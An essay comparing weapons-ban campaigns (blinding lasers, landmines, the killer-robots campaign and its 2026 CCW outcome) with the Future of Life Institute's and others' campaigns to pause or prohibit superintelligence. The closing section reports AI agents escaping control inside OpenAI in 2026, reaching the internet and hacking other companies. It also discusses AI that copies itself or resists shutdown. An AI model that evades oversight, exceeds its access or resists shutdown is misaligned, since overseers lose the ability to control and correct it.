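# Reusing the killer-robots ban campaign in frontier AI advocacy: bans, red lines and stigma

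## How campaigns win weapons bans, and how the killer-robots campaign has fared

Humanitarian disarmament is the effort to ban or restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people. Its methods took shape in the 1990s, when governments, the Red Cross and campaign groups secured treaties against blinding laser weapons (1995) and anti-personnel landmines (1997). A similar coalition won a treaty against cluster munitions in 2008, and another has worked for a treaty on "killer robots" since 2013. Advocates who fear the most advanced AI now use many of the same methods to demand a pause in its development, international red lines or a ban on superintelligence. Landmines had no civilian customers, but more than a billion people use AI, so it is unclear whether tactics made for banning weapons can restrain it.

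Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and companies' work to build stronger ones. Superintelligence means AI that would greatly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, though legal texts define it differently. An autonomous weapon, which the campaign calls a "killer robot", selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Such a weapon does not need frontier AI, or any AI, and some defensive systems have engaged targets without AI for decades.

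### The playbook

Most of these campaigns have passed through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty body in Geneva whose member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compares three campaigns that started there, against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons. It draws on earlier research on how international norms arise to list what successful campaigners do. The list is roughly as follows, with examples from several campaigns.

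1. Simple, emotional framing. The message has to be concrete enough to grasp at once, and it has to touch fear, bodily harm or a moral value. Opponents of incendiary weapons spoke of burning Vietnamese children.
2. Grafting. Campaigners present the new ban as an extension of one that people already accept, as when they called cluster munitions "de facto landmines".
3. Backing from established bodies. Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) act as gatekeepers for the whole field. When they took up small arms, negotiations on new norms followed; they passed over depleted uranium, and none did.
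4. Expert and celebrity voices. Specialists supply evidence and famous people supply attention. Princess Diana did the second for landmines when she visited partly cleared sites in Angola and Bosnia.
5. Naming and shaming. When CCW members began to negotiate on landmines in 1995, the campaign published lists that shamed the governments opposed to a ban and praised those in favour.
6. Coalitions with middle powers. Norway invited governments to Oslo to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions at a time when only 25 states had backed a declaration on the subject, and several European middle powers came along.
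7. A move to another forum. When consensus blocked progress in the CCW, supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans left it for negotiations of their own, where a two-thirds majority could carry a decision.

Both of the historical cases that Rosert and Sauer chose ended in a treaty, so comparing them can show what successful campaigns had in common but not how many failed campaigns did the same things. Rosert and Sauer say that their method cannot rank the tactics or identify a combination that is sufficient. The two successful campaigns were also not much alike, since diplomats and doctors won one of them, mostly in meetings, and the other was a mass movement.

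### Blinding lasers, 1995

From the mid-1960s, armed forces in roughly thirty countries took an interest in lasers. A laser weapon needs energy but no ammunition, and its beam travels faster than any projectile. Most military uses were routine, such as measuring distance, marking targets for guided munitions and simulating fire in training. But a beam that can destroy a tank's optical sensors can also blind its crew. Some people saw a weapon that disabled soldiers without killing them as an improvement.

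The first attempt to ban blinding lasers failed. At a Red Cross diplomatic conference in the 1970s, delegates classed them as "future weapons", and napalm, which had already done terrible damage, seemed far more urgent. Sweden and Switzerland tried again in 1986, this time treating the lasers as a separate issue. By then the technology had advanced, and some variants had reached the battlefield. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up certain "dangerous military activities", including the use of blinding lasers.

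The ICRC took up the issue in the same year. Between 1989 and 1991 it convened four meetings of experts on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions, without appealing to the public or shaming anyone. The experts backed a ban, but they had to answer the objection that blinding a soldier seems better than killing him. They replied that the injury is sudden and permanent, since surgeons cannot rebuild the damaged parts of the eye and no prosthesis helps. Sight supplies eighty to ninety per cent of a person's sensory stimulation, so losing it was likely to bring shock, depression and isolation. Governments would also have to pay for the care of blinded veterans. People could imagine being blind even though the weapon was unfamiliar to them.

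Support for a ban then widened. Human Rights Watch reframed blinding lasers as a human rights concern, groups such as Pax Christi backed a ban, and France and Sweden helped bring about the CCW's first Review Conference, with the lasers on its agenda. The decisive change was that the United States, which had opposed a ban, became a leading supporter and prepared the way for one by adopting a national policy of not using such weapons.

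The remaining dispute was over scope. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, while the United States and Britain wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, which would exclude accidental injuries. The American side prevailed in a closed meeting, and in October 1995, in Vienna, states adopted the ban as the CCW's Protocol IV. The narrow wording mattered because it let armies keep the rest of their laser technology.

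Rosert and Sauer call Protocol IV the only weapons ban that states have negotiated inside the CCW. They also class it as preventive, although that label is slightly inaccurate because they describe earlier battlefield use. Protocol IV is the standard precedent for banning a weapon before it has any victims. It is also nearly the only one, since Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, knew of no other technology that states had banned pre-emptively.

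### Landmines, 1997

Landmines presented the opposite problem, because they were familiar and few people objected to them. Critics had called mines barbarous and cowardly when they first appeared in the nineteenth century, but by the 1980s governments regarded them as lawful and defensive, and soldiers thought them indispensable. A 1980 CCW protocol restricted them only weakly.

Three small organisations with experience in the field, among them Physicians for Human Rights, began to publish reports and appeals. In 1992 six groups launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which by 1996, under Jody Williams, was a network of 600 organisations from more than 40 countries. The campaigners tried to change how people thought of mines. Data from field hospitals showed for the first time how many people mines injured and where, and photographs of amputees showed who some of those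 people were. Other studies measured the cost of clearing land, the farmland that could not be worked and the income that survivors lost. The campaign also challenged the military case for mines, using research which found that they had limited offensive value and a negligible effect on how wars ended.

Campaigners were not always scrupulous. They presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary", as Rosert and Sauer note. This helped their case because the law of war requires fighters to distinguish between civilians and combatants, so a weapon that mostly hits civilians looks unlawful in itself.

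Governments began to act one by one. The United States suspended mine exports, and in 1994 President Clinton called for the "eventual elimination" of mines. Belgium passed the first national ban. France asked for the first CCW Review Conference. The conference banned blinding lasers but disappointed the mine campaigners. Its members distinguished anti-personnel mines from anti-tank mines, and "dumb" mines from "smart" ones, but banned none of them outright.

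Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then started a separate process outside the UN in 1996. Its rules made a ban much easier to reach. Decisions needed only a two-thirds majority, and only states that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights. Other states could attend as observers, on the same footing as the campaign groups. Regional conferences brought in governments that had little voice in Geneva. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States took part, tried to weaken the text and did not sign it. After 14 months of negotiation, states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. It bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. In a speech reproduced in Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, Williams put the number of signatories at 121 and credited cooperation between small and middle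 powers and civil society. The ICBL won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

Horowitz and Macdonald add a reason for the landmine campaign's success that gives the campaigners less credit. By the 1990s, major armies could mostly do without mines because newer technologies were better at guarding borders and slowing down troops. The US insisted that the Korean peninsula was an exception, and it may have been.

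### How stigma can reach states that never sign

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the states with the largest arsenals usually do not join. Campaigners answer that stigma, a shared judgement that making or using the weapon is shameful, will restrain those states anyway. Scholars have used the landmine case to work out how this might happen.

Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, argued that campaign groups working across borders can teach states what their security interests are, even on military questions, where scholars had usually assumed that states decide for themselves. Campaigners against mines did this by grafting, or linking a new norm to an established one. Mines, like weapons of mass destruction, threaten masses of people, kill indiscriminately and tend to escape the control of those who use them. Many people already regarded weapons of mass destruction as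 unusable, so if the comparison held, campaigners could demand that governments give up mines altogether rather than just handle them with more care.

Each government that publicly renounces mines helps make renunciation normal, and the governments that hold out begin to look deviant. Theorists of norms put the tipping point at about a third of all states, provided that some influential ones are among them. Past that point the remaining governments join in what the literature calls a norm cascade, some from conviction and others to protect their reputation. For this to work, people must be able to tell shameful weapons from acceptable ones, as they easily can with landmines, which is why campaigners prize a bright line.

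In *Norms without the great powers*, Bower argues that treaties sit inside a wider social system that puts pressure on members and non-members alike. He chose the mine ban as a hard case because several major military powers rejected it. He found that it had still changed behaviour widely, both among its members, without any great power to enforce it, and among outsiders including the United States. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, a number of states outside the treaty have adopted part of the norm and support a complete prohibition at some point in the future. They cannot simply ignore the rule, and have to engage with expectations that they officially reject. But Bower also records that some of these states look for alternative legal arrangements that would still permit certain uses of mines.

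The claim is therefore that governments show restraint and justify their conduct, not that they obey the ban. The restraint looked impressive as of 2020, when Rosert and Sauer wrote that the treaty had almost completely halted the use and production of anti-personnel mines and the trade in them. Horowitz and Macdonald had earlier put global stockpiles at about 50 million, down from 100 million in the 1990s. The case doesn't show how much of this was due to stigma. If mines had already lost most of their military value, a government that gave them up without signing may have done so out of shame or because it hardly wanted them, and an outside observer couldn't tell which. A better test would involve a weapon, or another technology, that powerful states badly wanted to keep.

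### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

Autonomous weapons come closer to that description. Opposition to them began among academics who warned about military uses of AI in the early 2000s. In 2009 some of them formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which spent the next few years warning other experts. Political attention came only when Human Rights Watch took up the cause. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed in October 2012 and launched in 2013. Horowitz and Macdonald count ten founding organisations, several of which had belonged to the ICBL, and two of its leading figures, Jody Williams and Mary Wareham, had campaigned against landmines. The coalition grew from 64 member organisations in 28 countries in 2017 to 160 in 66 countries by May 2020.

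The campaigners reused what had worked in earlier campaigns. They chose a blunt, frightening name and repeated the legal argument made against mines, that a machine could not tell a soldier from a civilian or weigh civilian harm against military gain. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International wrote reports that newspapers covered. Thousands of AI researchers and public figures, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, signed open letters. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit outside the coalition that shares its aims, organised some of these letters and paid for a widely seen film. The campaign commissioned international polls, in which growing majorities in many countries opposed the weapons. Its members briefed diplomats in Geneva and New York and lobbied ministries at home. Rosert and Sauer thought in 2020 that the campaigners had copied their predecessors too closely, but they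 did not doubt the campaign's influence. Governments almost unanimously credited civil society with putting the subject on the UN's agenda.

Autonomous weapons reached the UN's agenda quickly. A UN investigator, Christof Heyns, reported on them to the Human Rights Council in the summer of 2013, and governments raised them in the General Assembly's disarmament committee later that year. CCW members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and a formal group of government experts first met in 2017. The group was to discuss the subject and report back but had no authority to prepare a treaty, and campaigners began describing the process as going slow and aiming low. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, put autonomous weapons on his disarmament agenda in 2018 and later set a 2026 deadline for opening negotiations.

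Support among states at first grew more slowly than the coalition, then much faster. In early 2020, thirty CCW members backed the campaign's call for a ban, most of them from the Global South, with Austria the only one from the European Union. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number at 98 in November 2026. Support clearly grew, but the figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one counted supporters of a ban, while a state can favour a "legally binding instrument" that forbids some systems and only regulates others. The gatekeepers also moved towards the campaign's position. In 2020 the ICRC was still moving towards openly demanding new law. By August 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, was calling for a binding instrument, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*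 (2026) reported.

This support could have become a negotiation at the CCW's seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. A compromise from the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer allowed an extra year, with 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

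Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority still backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and delegates spent most of the week on its wording. Løvold (2026) follows the changes almost hour by hour in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By Thursday evening all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled most of the delegates, and then, after several more concessions, "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the screen in the closed meeting showed a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both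 had been removed by half past three.

States eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but they did not commit to a binding treaty. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), countries have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional.

Accounts differ slightly on who weakened the outcome. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, but attributed the weakening to Russia. Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, names the United States alongside Russia in his headline, although the last objections in his chronology all came from Russia.

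The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament after more than ten years of talks. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, used the same words but conceded that the glass might be half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, criticized the "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay put civilians at risk. According to Farge, some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the UN framework, which would not require all 128 parties to agree.

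## The Future of Life Institute from Slaughterbots to the Superintelligence Statement

The Future of Life Institute, which backed the killer-robots campaign from outside, later organised the best-known demands to halt frontier AI. Its founders in 2014 included the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. A forum post written for the Institute around 2020, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, connected the two causes by treating limits on such weapons as practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people in all areas. One reader objected that the groundwork should be for developing AGI responsibly, not for banning it. A defender of the post replied that rival powers had to show they could agree on something their armed forces cared about, and considered the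 biological weapons treaty a better model than the landmine treaty.

### The 2015 letter

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, came to the subject of autonomous weapons in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed to ask for his support. His first idea was a code of conduct forbidding computer scientists to design algorithms that can decide to kill people. Russell (2022) writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that he later decided campaigners had made a strategic mistake by concentrating on machines that hit civilians by accident. He also doubted that moral arguments would sway governments that distrusted each other's morals.

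When Russell spoke to CCW members in Geneva in 2015, he appealed to their self-interest. An armed quadcopter could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish and kill with three grams of explosive. An attacker could launch a million of them at once from a shipping container, since nobody would need to supervise each one, and that would make them cheap weapons of mass destruction. The talk made him very popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British.

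Russell and his allies concluded that they needed "more than PowerPoint presentations". On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, they released a letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The letter has no named addressee, and its definition excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. The signatories argued that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and warlords through the black market. They also used grafting, comparing themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. They had a professional interest to protect as well, because they feared that the public might turn against AI as a whole if some researchers built weapons.

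Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed. The AI researchers' names mattered more, because they showed that the people able to build these weapons did not want to. A copy kept by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. Russell's later figures are 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others, so researchers remained about one in seven signatories. The *Financial Times* supported a ban, but the American and British governments did not.

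### *Slaughterbots* and its critics

Newspapers kept illustrating stories about autonomous weapons with pictures of the Terminator. Russell thought this misled the public into seeing the weapons as science fiction or believing that the danger was a conscious machine that hated people. He wanted a film that showed the real problem, and in 2017 the Institute paid for *Slaughterbots*. In one storyline, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny killer quadcopter as a sales pitch. In the other, unknown attackers use such drones against the US Congress and against university students in several countries.

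Slaughterbots opened at a CCW meeting in November 2017 and soon had millions of views. The press began to use stills from it instead of images of the Terminator, and many of Russell's colleagues thought its fictional sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. When the Future of Life Institute (2021) released a sequel, it asked viewers to sign an Amnesty International petition before the next UN meeting and announced a panel with the managing director of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

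Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), who had led the Pentagon working group behind US policy on autonomous weapons, objected to the first film within weeks. "As a piece of propaganda, it works great," he wrote in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), but as an argument for a ban it "fails miserably". He agreed that engineers could build the drones. What he disputed were four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes:

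- Governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There would be no effective defence against them.
- Governments could not keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks.

Scharre pointed out that the US government was already working on ways to jam, hack and shoot down small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also believed it was too late to keep terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. If he was right, the kind of treaty Russell wanted could not prevent attacks with such weapons, though it might still keep more sophisticated ones off the market.

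Russell and several co-authors from the Institute answered point by point. In his rejoinder, posted by CNAS (2018), Scharre thanked them and wrote that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about "sociology, politics, and how human institutions react to technology". Russell's case, as he restated it in 2022, depends on scale. If one person can type a command and kill a million people, he thinks the weapon is self-evidently one of mass destruction. He also argued that a conflict could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious threshold, whereas using nuclear weapons would cross one. In the forum discussion, a defender of the film partly conceded the point about terrorists and said the greater risk was smaller states making or buying the drones. The same defender said the film was "meant to be speculative", like *The Day After*, the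 1983 television drama about nuclear war.

After thirteen homemade drones attacked a Russian air base in Syria, Scharre (2018) predicted in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* that there would be more such attacks, with more autonomy, but not on the scale of mass destruction. Russell's main example from the following years, the Turkish Kargu, fits that forecast fairly well. According to a UN report, this drone, which is the size of a dinner plate, hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. On this evidence, the film was right that the technology was close and the Russian ambassador was wrong, but massacres like those in the film remain speculation.

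### The 2018 pledge

In 2018 the organisers asked AI companies and researchers to sign a pledge, which Tegmark announced at a conference in Stockholm on 18 July. Signatories promised to take no part in developing, making, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons, and to give no support to others who did. Because there were no laws against the weapons, the signatories would hold themselves to a higher standard, according to the text in The Next Web (2018). Conn (2018) reported in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* that more than 160 companies and organisations signed, along with 2,400 individuals. Google DeepMind signed as a company, and Hassabis and Musk signed again as individuals.

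The campaign tried to stigmatize autonomous weapons within the AI profession. Tegmark called them "as disgusting and destabilizing as bioweapons". Some robotics firms may have given up business by signing, but most signatories probably gave up little, since most AI researchers had no interest in building weapons, according to the 2015 letter.

Twenty-six countries backed some kind of ban when Conn wrote, and Russell counted only 30 in 2022. He judged that policy advocacy, public outreach and private talks among experts had all "yielded little progress so far". The private talks were held at Tegmark's house in late 2019 and included opponents of a ban. The group considered outlawing only small anti-personnel weapons, by setting a minimum weight and explosive payload. Russell thought this better than nothing, but feared it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and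 lose the moral stigma that a total ban preserves. The larger total of 98 states came later and was for a looser demand, so it is hard to credit to the letter, the film or the pledge.

### The six-month pause

On 22 March 2023 the Institute published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories would not agree. More than 30,000 people signed, again including Musk. In 2015 AI researchers had refused to build autonomous weapons, which required no sacrifice from most of them, but the 2023 signatories wanted the industry to interrupt work on its main product.

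No pause followed, and six months later Albergotti (2023) reported in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only adopted AI faster. Musk started his own AI company, xAI. After a year, the Future of Life Institute conceded that the pause had not happened and concluded that the developers' "primary commitment is to speed and their own competitive advantage". Tegmark's explanation was that many corporate leaders privately wanted to stop but none could do so alone.

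In an interview reprinted as AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the “pause” letter*, Tegmark said that AI researchers and executives were anxious about existential risk but kept quiet for fear of ridicule, and that the letter's "key goal" had been to make it safe to speak. Earlier evidence supports his claim that this was the goal all along. *Why They're Worried* (2023) draws on interviews with signatories from about three months after the letter. Very few had signed because they thought it might bring about a pause, and none had strong confidence that a pause was realistic. Olle Häggström, another signatory, told Analytics India Magazine that he did not regard the letter as a failure, because it had drawn attention to safety.

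People talked about AI risk much more openly after March 2023, but it is harder to say how much of that was due to the letter. ChatGPT had come out in late 2022, and industry insiders were already warning of existential danger almost every week. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The letter and the statement came out within about ten weeks of each other, so nobody can separate their effects.

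The letters also divided people who might have been allies. Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and pollution, were often furious. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) records that some accused prominent signatories of trying to hold back competitors for financial gain, and others said the letters diverted attention from existing harms. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, called the Center for AI Safety's statement "openly regulatory interference".

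### The Superintelligence Statement

The Institute's next demand was shorter and much broader. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that on 22 October 2025 the Institute released a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) is the press release from the same day, although the Institute's web copy is dated March 2026. The release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks and gives the results of a poll commissioned for the launch.

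The pause letter had specified its addressees, a model and a number of months, so its failure was clear by September 2023. The Superintelligence Statement has no addressee, deadline or means of enforcement, which made it easier to sign but harder to act on. The policy analyst Dean Ball complained that it didn't explain how a moratorium would work. According to the Center for AI Safety, the blogger Scott Alexander was among those who replied that statements of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. The statement's supporters also described it differently in the same press release. Tegmark said that "experts want to ban it", while Russell said "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense."

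The Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and almost 65,000 in its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* soon afterwards. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015. But the campaign relied mainly on its famous names, and these were a far more mixed group than in 2015. Each kind of signature seems meant to deal with a particular doubt:

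- **AI scientists.** Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists alive, make it difficult to dismiss superintelligence as fantasy. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta add the word of people who see the work from inside.
- **Security officials.** Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, are there for people who think a halt would be naive about rival powers.
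- **Clergy.** The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti turn a technical risk into a moral question, and they have congregations.
- **Royalty and actors.** Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, bring attention, as his mother, Princess Diana, did for the landmine campaign.
- **Political opponents.** Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed alongside Rice, so neither American party can easily call this the other side's cause.
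- **Business people.** Richard Branson and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, are hard to portray as enemies of technology.

One signatory, Beatrice Fihn, comes from humanitarian disarmament. She led the campaign for the treaty banning nuclear weapons and later founded Lex International, which has followed the killer-robots talks closely. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Hassabis, one of them, had signed the earlier calls in 2015 and 2018, which concerned weapons that his company did not make.

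### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 about 90 people gathered in a New Orleans hotel for a secret meeting, without knowing who else was coming. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes church leaders sitting beside trade unionists, and left-wing organisers beside Trump supporters. Nobody from the AI industry was there. The Institute had left companies out on purpose because Emilia Javorsky, who runs its Futures Program, had noticed that corporate interests end up dominating such meetings. At a 2017 conference, by contrast, it had drawn up 23 principles for AI with the support of Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

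The group agreed more easily than it had expected, and 94 per cent of those present supported even the least popular proposal. The result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), appeared on 4 March. It contains 33 principles, according to Hardin's “*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*” (2026). One repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence. Others would forbid AI systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown, require companies to label AI-generated content, and make executives criminally liable for some harms to children.

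The child-protection clauses help explain who signed. The American Federation of Teachers was already working on rules for AI in schools, and its president, Randi Weingarten, thought lawmakers would take more notice if unions, churches and allies from both parties made the same demands. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Parents RISE! and other parents' groups endorsed the text, as did Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a long-standing critic of the technology industry, also signed. The text's breadth partly answers the 2023 complaint that campaigners ignored present harms.

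It may also have changed what the campaign can achieve. Five days after publication, the Institute announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. These measures are a real government response, but they do not address superintelligence.

The mass petition, *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) from the online campaign group Ekō, is vaguer still. It has a target of one million signatures. Signatories ask governments and companies to protect human dignity and work and to hold AI companies accountable, but the text they sign does not mention superintelligence or a ban. Above that text, Ekō makes the bolder claim that some of the most powerful systems are "explicitly designed to resist being stopped", but offers no evidence. The Declaration contains only a demand that developers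 not build such systems.

To reach voters, the Institute launched an advertising campaign in five states with a budget of up to $8 million. As a charity under US tax law, it cannot endorse candidates. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes the Institute as well funded. Musk gave it $10 million for research grants in 2015, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, donated tokens then valued at more than $600 million. The Institute also has a link to the industry through Tallinn, who was an early investor in Anthropic. These ties do not show that donors chose its demands, and a pause would have hurt Anthropic as well as its rivals. The Institute's critics in Silicon Valley and the White House instead complain that its warnings slow innovation and help China.

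### Which tactics carried over

The table covers the killer-robots campaign as a whole, with the Institute's part in it, and the frontier AI campaigns described above.

| Tactic | Killer robots | Frontier AI | Counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, frightening message | "Killer robots" | "Race to replace", superintelligence | Yes, but more abstract |
| Grafting | Bans on biological weapons and blinding lasers | Drug testing, shutdown rules for nuclear plants | Partly: mostly product safety, not weapons law |
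| Expert letter | 2015 letter | 2023 letter, 2025 Statement | Yes |
| Celebrities | Hawking, Musk | Prince Harry, Meghan, Stephen Fry | Yes |
| Film | *Slaughterbots* and its sequel | Online videos, advertising, a contest for digital artists | Partly |
| Opinion polls | Polls in many countries | Polls in the United States | Yes |
| Mass petition | Amnesty International | Ekō | Yes |
| Established gatekeepers | Human Rights Watch, the ICRC | Unions, churches, consumer groups | Partly |
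| Shaming | Governments that oppose a treaty | AI companies and their owners | Yes, with a new target |
| Pledge not to build | 2018 pledge | No leading AI company has made one | None |
| Identified victims | Few, such as the fighters in Libya | Families harmed by chatbots | None for superintelligence |
| Sponsoring states | 98 for a binding instrument | No bloc | None |
| Treaty forum | CCW | No equivalent talks | None |

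The frontier AI campaign has no victims of superintelligence to show, partly because the technology does not exist yet. The campaign against blinding lasers managed with very few victims, but its experts could describe an injury that everyone understood. Parents such as Garcia give the frontier AI campaign human faces, but what they have suffered supports the case for safer chatbots, which companies could supply while still racing towards superintelligence.

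The lack of sponsoring states is more serious. Within a year of the killer-robots campaign's launch, governments were raising the issue at the UN. The Institute has instead gained the support of former officials, including Rice, seven former members of the US Congress and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. They lend the cause authority, but none can propose a resolution or invite other countries to negotiate, as Norway and Canada did for earlier bans.

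## The case for campaigning to prohibit superintelligence

ControlAI, a non-profit run by Andrea Miotti, seeks support from serving politicians. Three other groups campaign for a halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which has studied the control of advanced AI since the early 2000s, drafts treaties. PauseAI holds marches and wants work on AGI to stop until effective regulation is in place, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. Stop AI has blockaded an AI company's offices, and its interim leader described its aim as a "permanent global ban" in KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025). The four groups make different demands but use much the same argument.

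### The argument and its precedents

The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system.
2. No state would gain from a system it could not control.
3. A flat ban is easier to explain and defend than finely tuned regulation.
4. Building superintelligence takes scarce chips and very large sites, which inspectors could watch.
5. People can keep the useful AI they already have while the law forbids the step to superintelligence.

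If all five are true, a ban would be enforceable and fairly cheap, and no government would have a good reason to refuse it.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues for the premise about control in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead only after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne points out that AI scientists have no such calculation, and that leading ones warn they see no technical means of controlling systems more intelligent than people. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a superintelligent system could also copy itself, improve itself and resist being shut down.

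Events in 2026 gave campaigners a more concrete example. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had published a bestselling book in September 2025 arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. An anniversary post with the same title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet and by July were hacking other companies. Those agents were not superintelligent, so the episode doesn't prove that nobody could control a stronger system. But it is hard to see why a company that lost control of weaker agents should expect to do better with stronger ones.

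Part of this premise is true by definition. The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* defines superintelligent AI as systems that can "escape human oversight", among other things, so a system that people could reliably control would not count. Whether companies are about to build a system they can't control is still an open question. According to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, superintelligence could arrive before 2030. The disarmament precedents have no bearing on this question. Nobody expected landmines to outwit a government, although they did escape the control of the armies that laid them in the sense that they went on killing after the war.

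The most attractive part of the case is Browne's claim that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control, so all governments could in principle agree on a prohibition. If he is right, neither the United States nor China would gain by winning the race between them, and a ban would avoid the obstacle that has held up the killer-robots treaty, which is that powerful states want to keep the weapon. But the argument persuades only governments that already accept that nobody can control superintelligence. A government that trusts its engineers to control it will still see something to gain, and one that doesn't may fear that its rival trusts its own.

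The landmine ban only weakly supports the case for campaigning to prohibit superintelligence, because major armies no longer needed landmines much. Price's argument that campaigners teach states their security interests is more relevant, because Browne and ControlAI are trying to do this.

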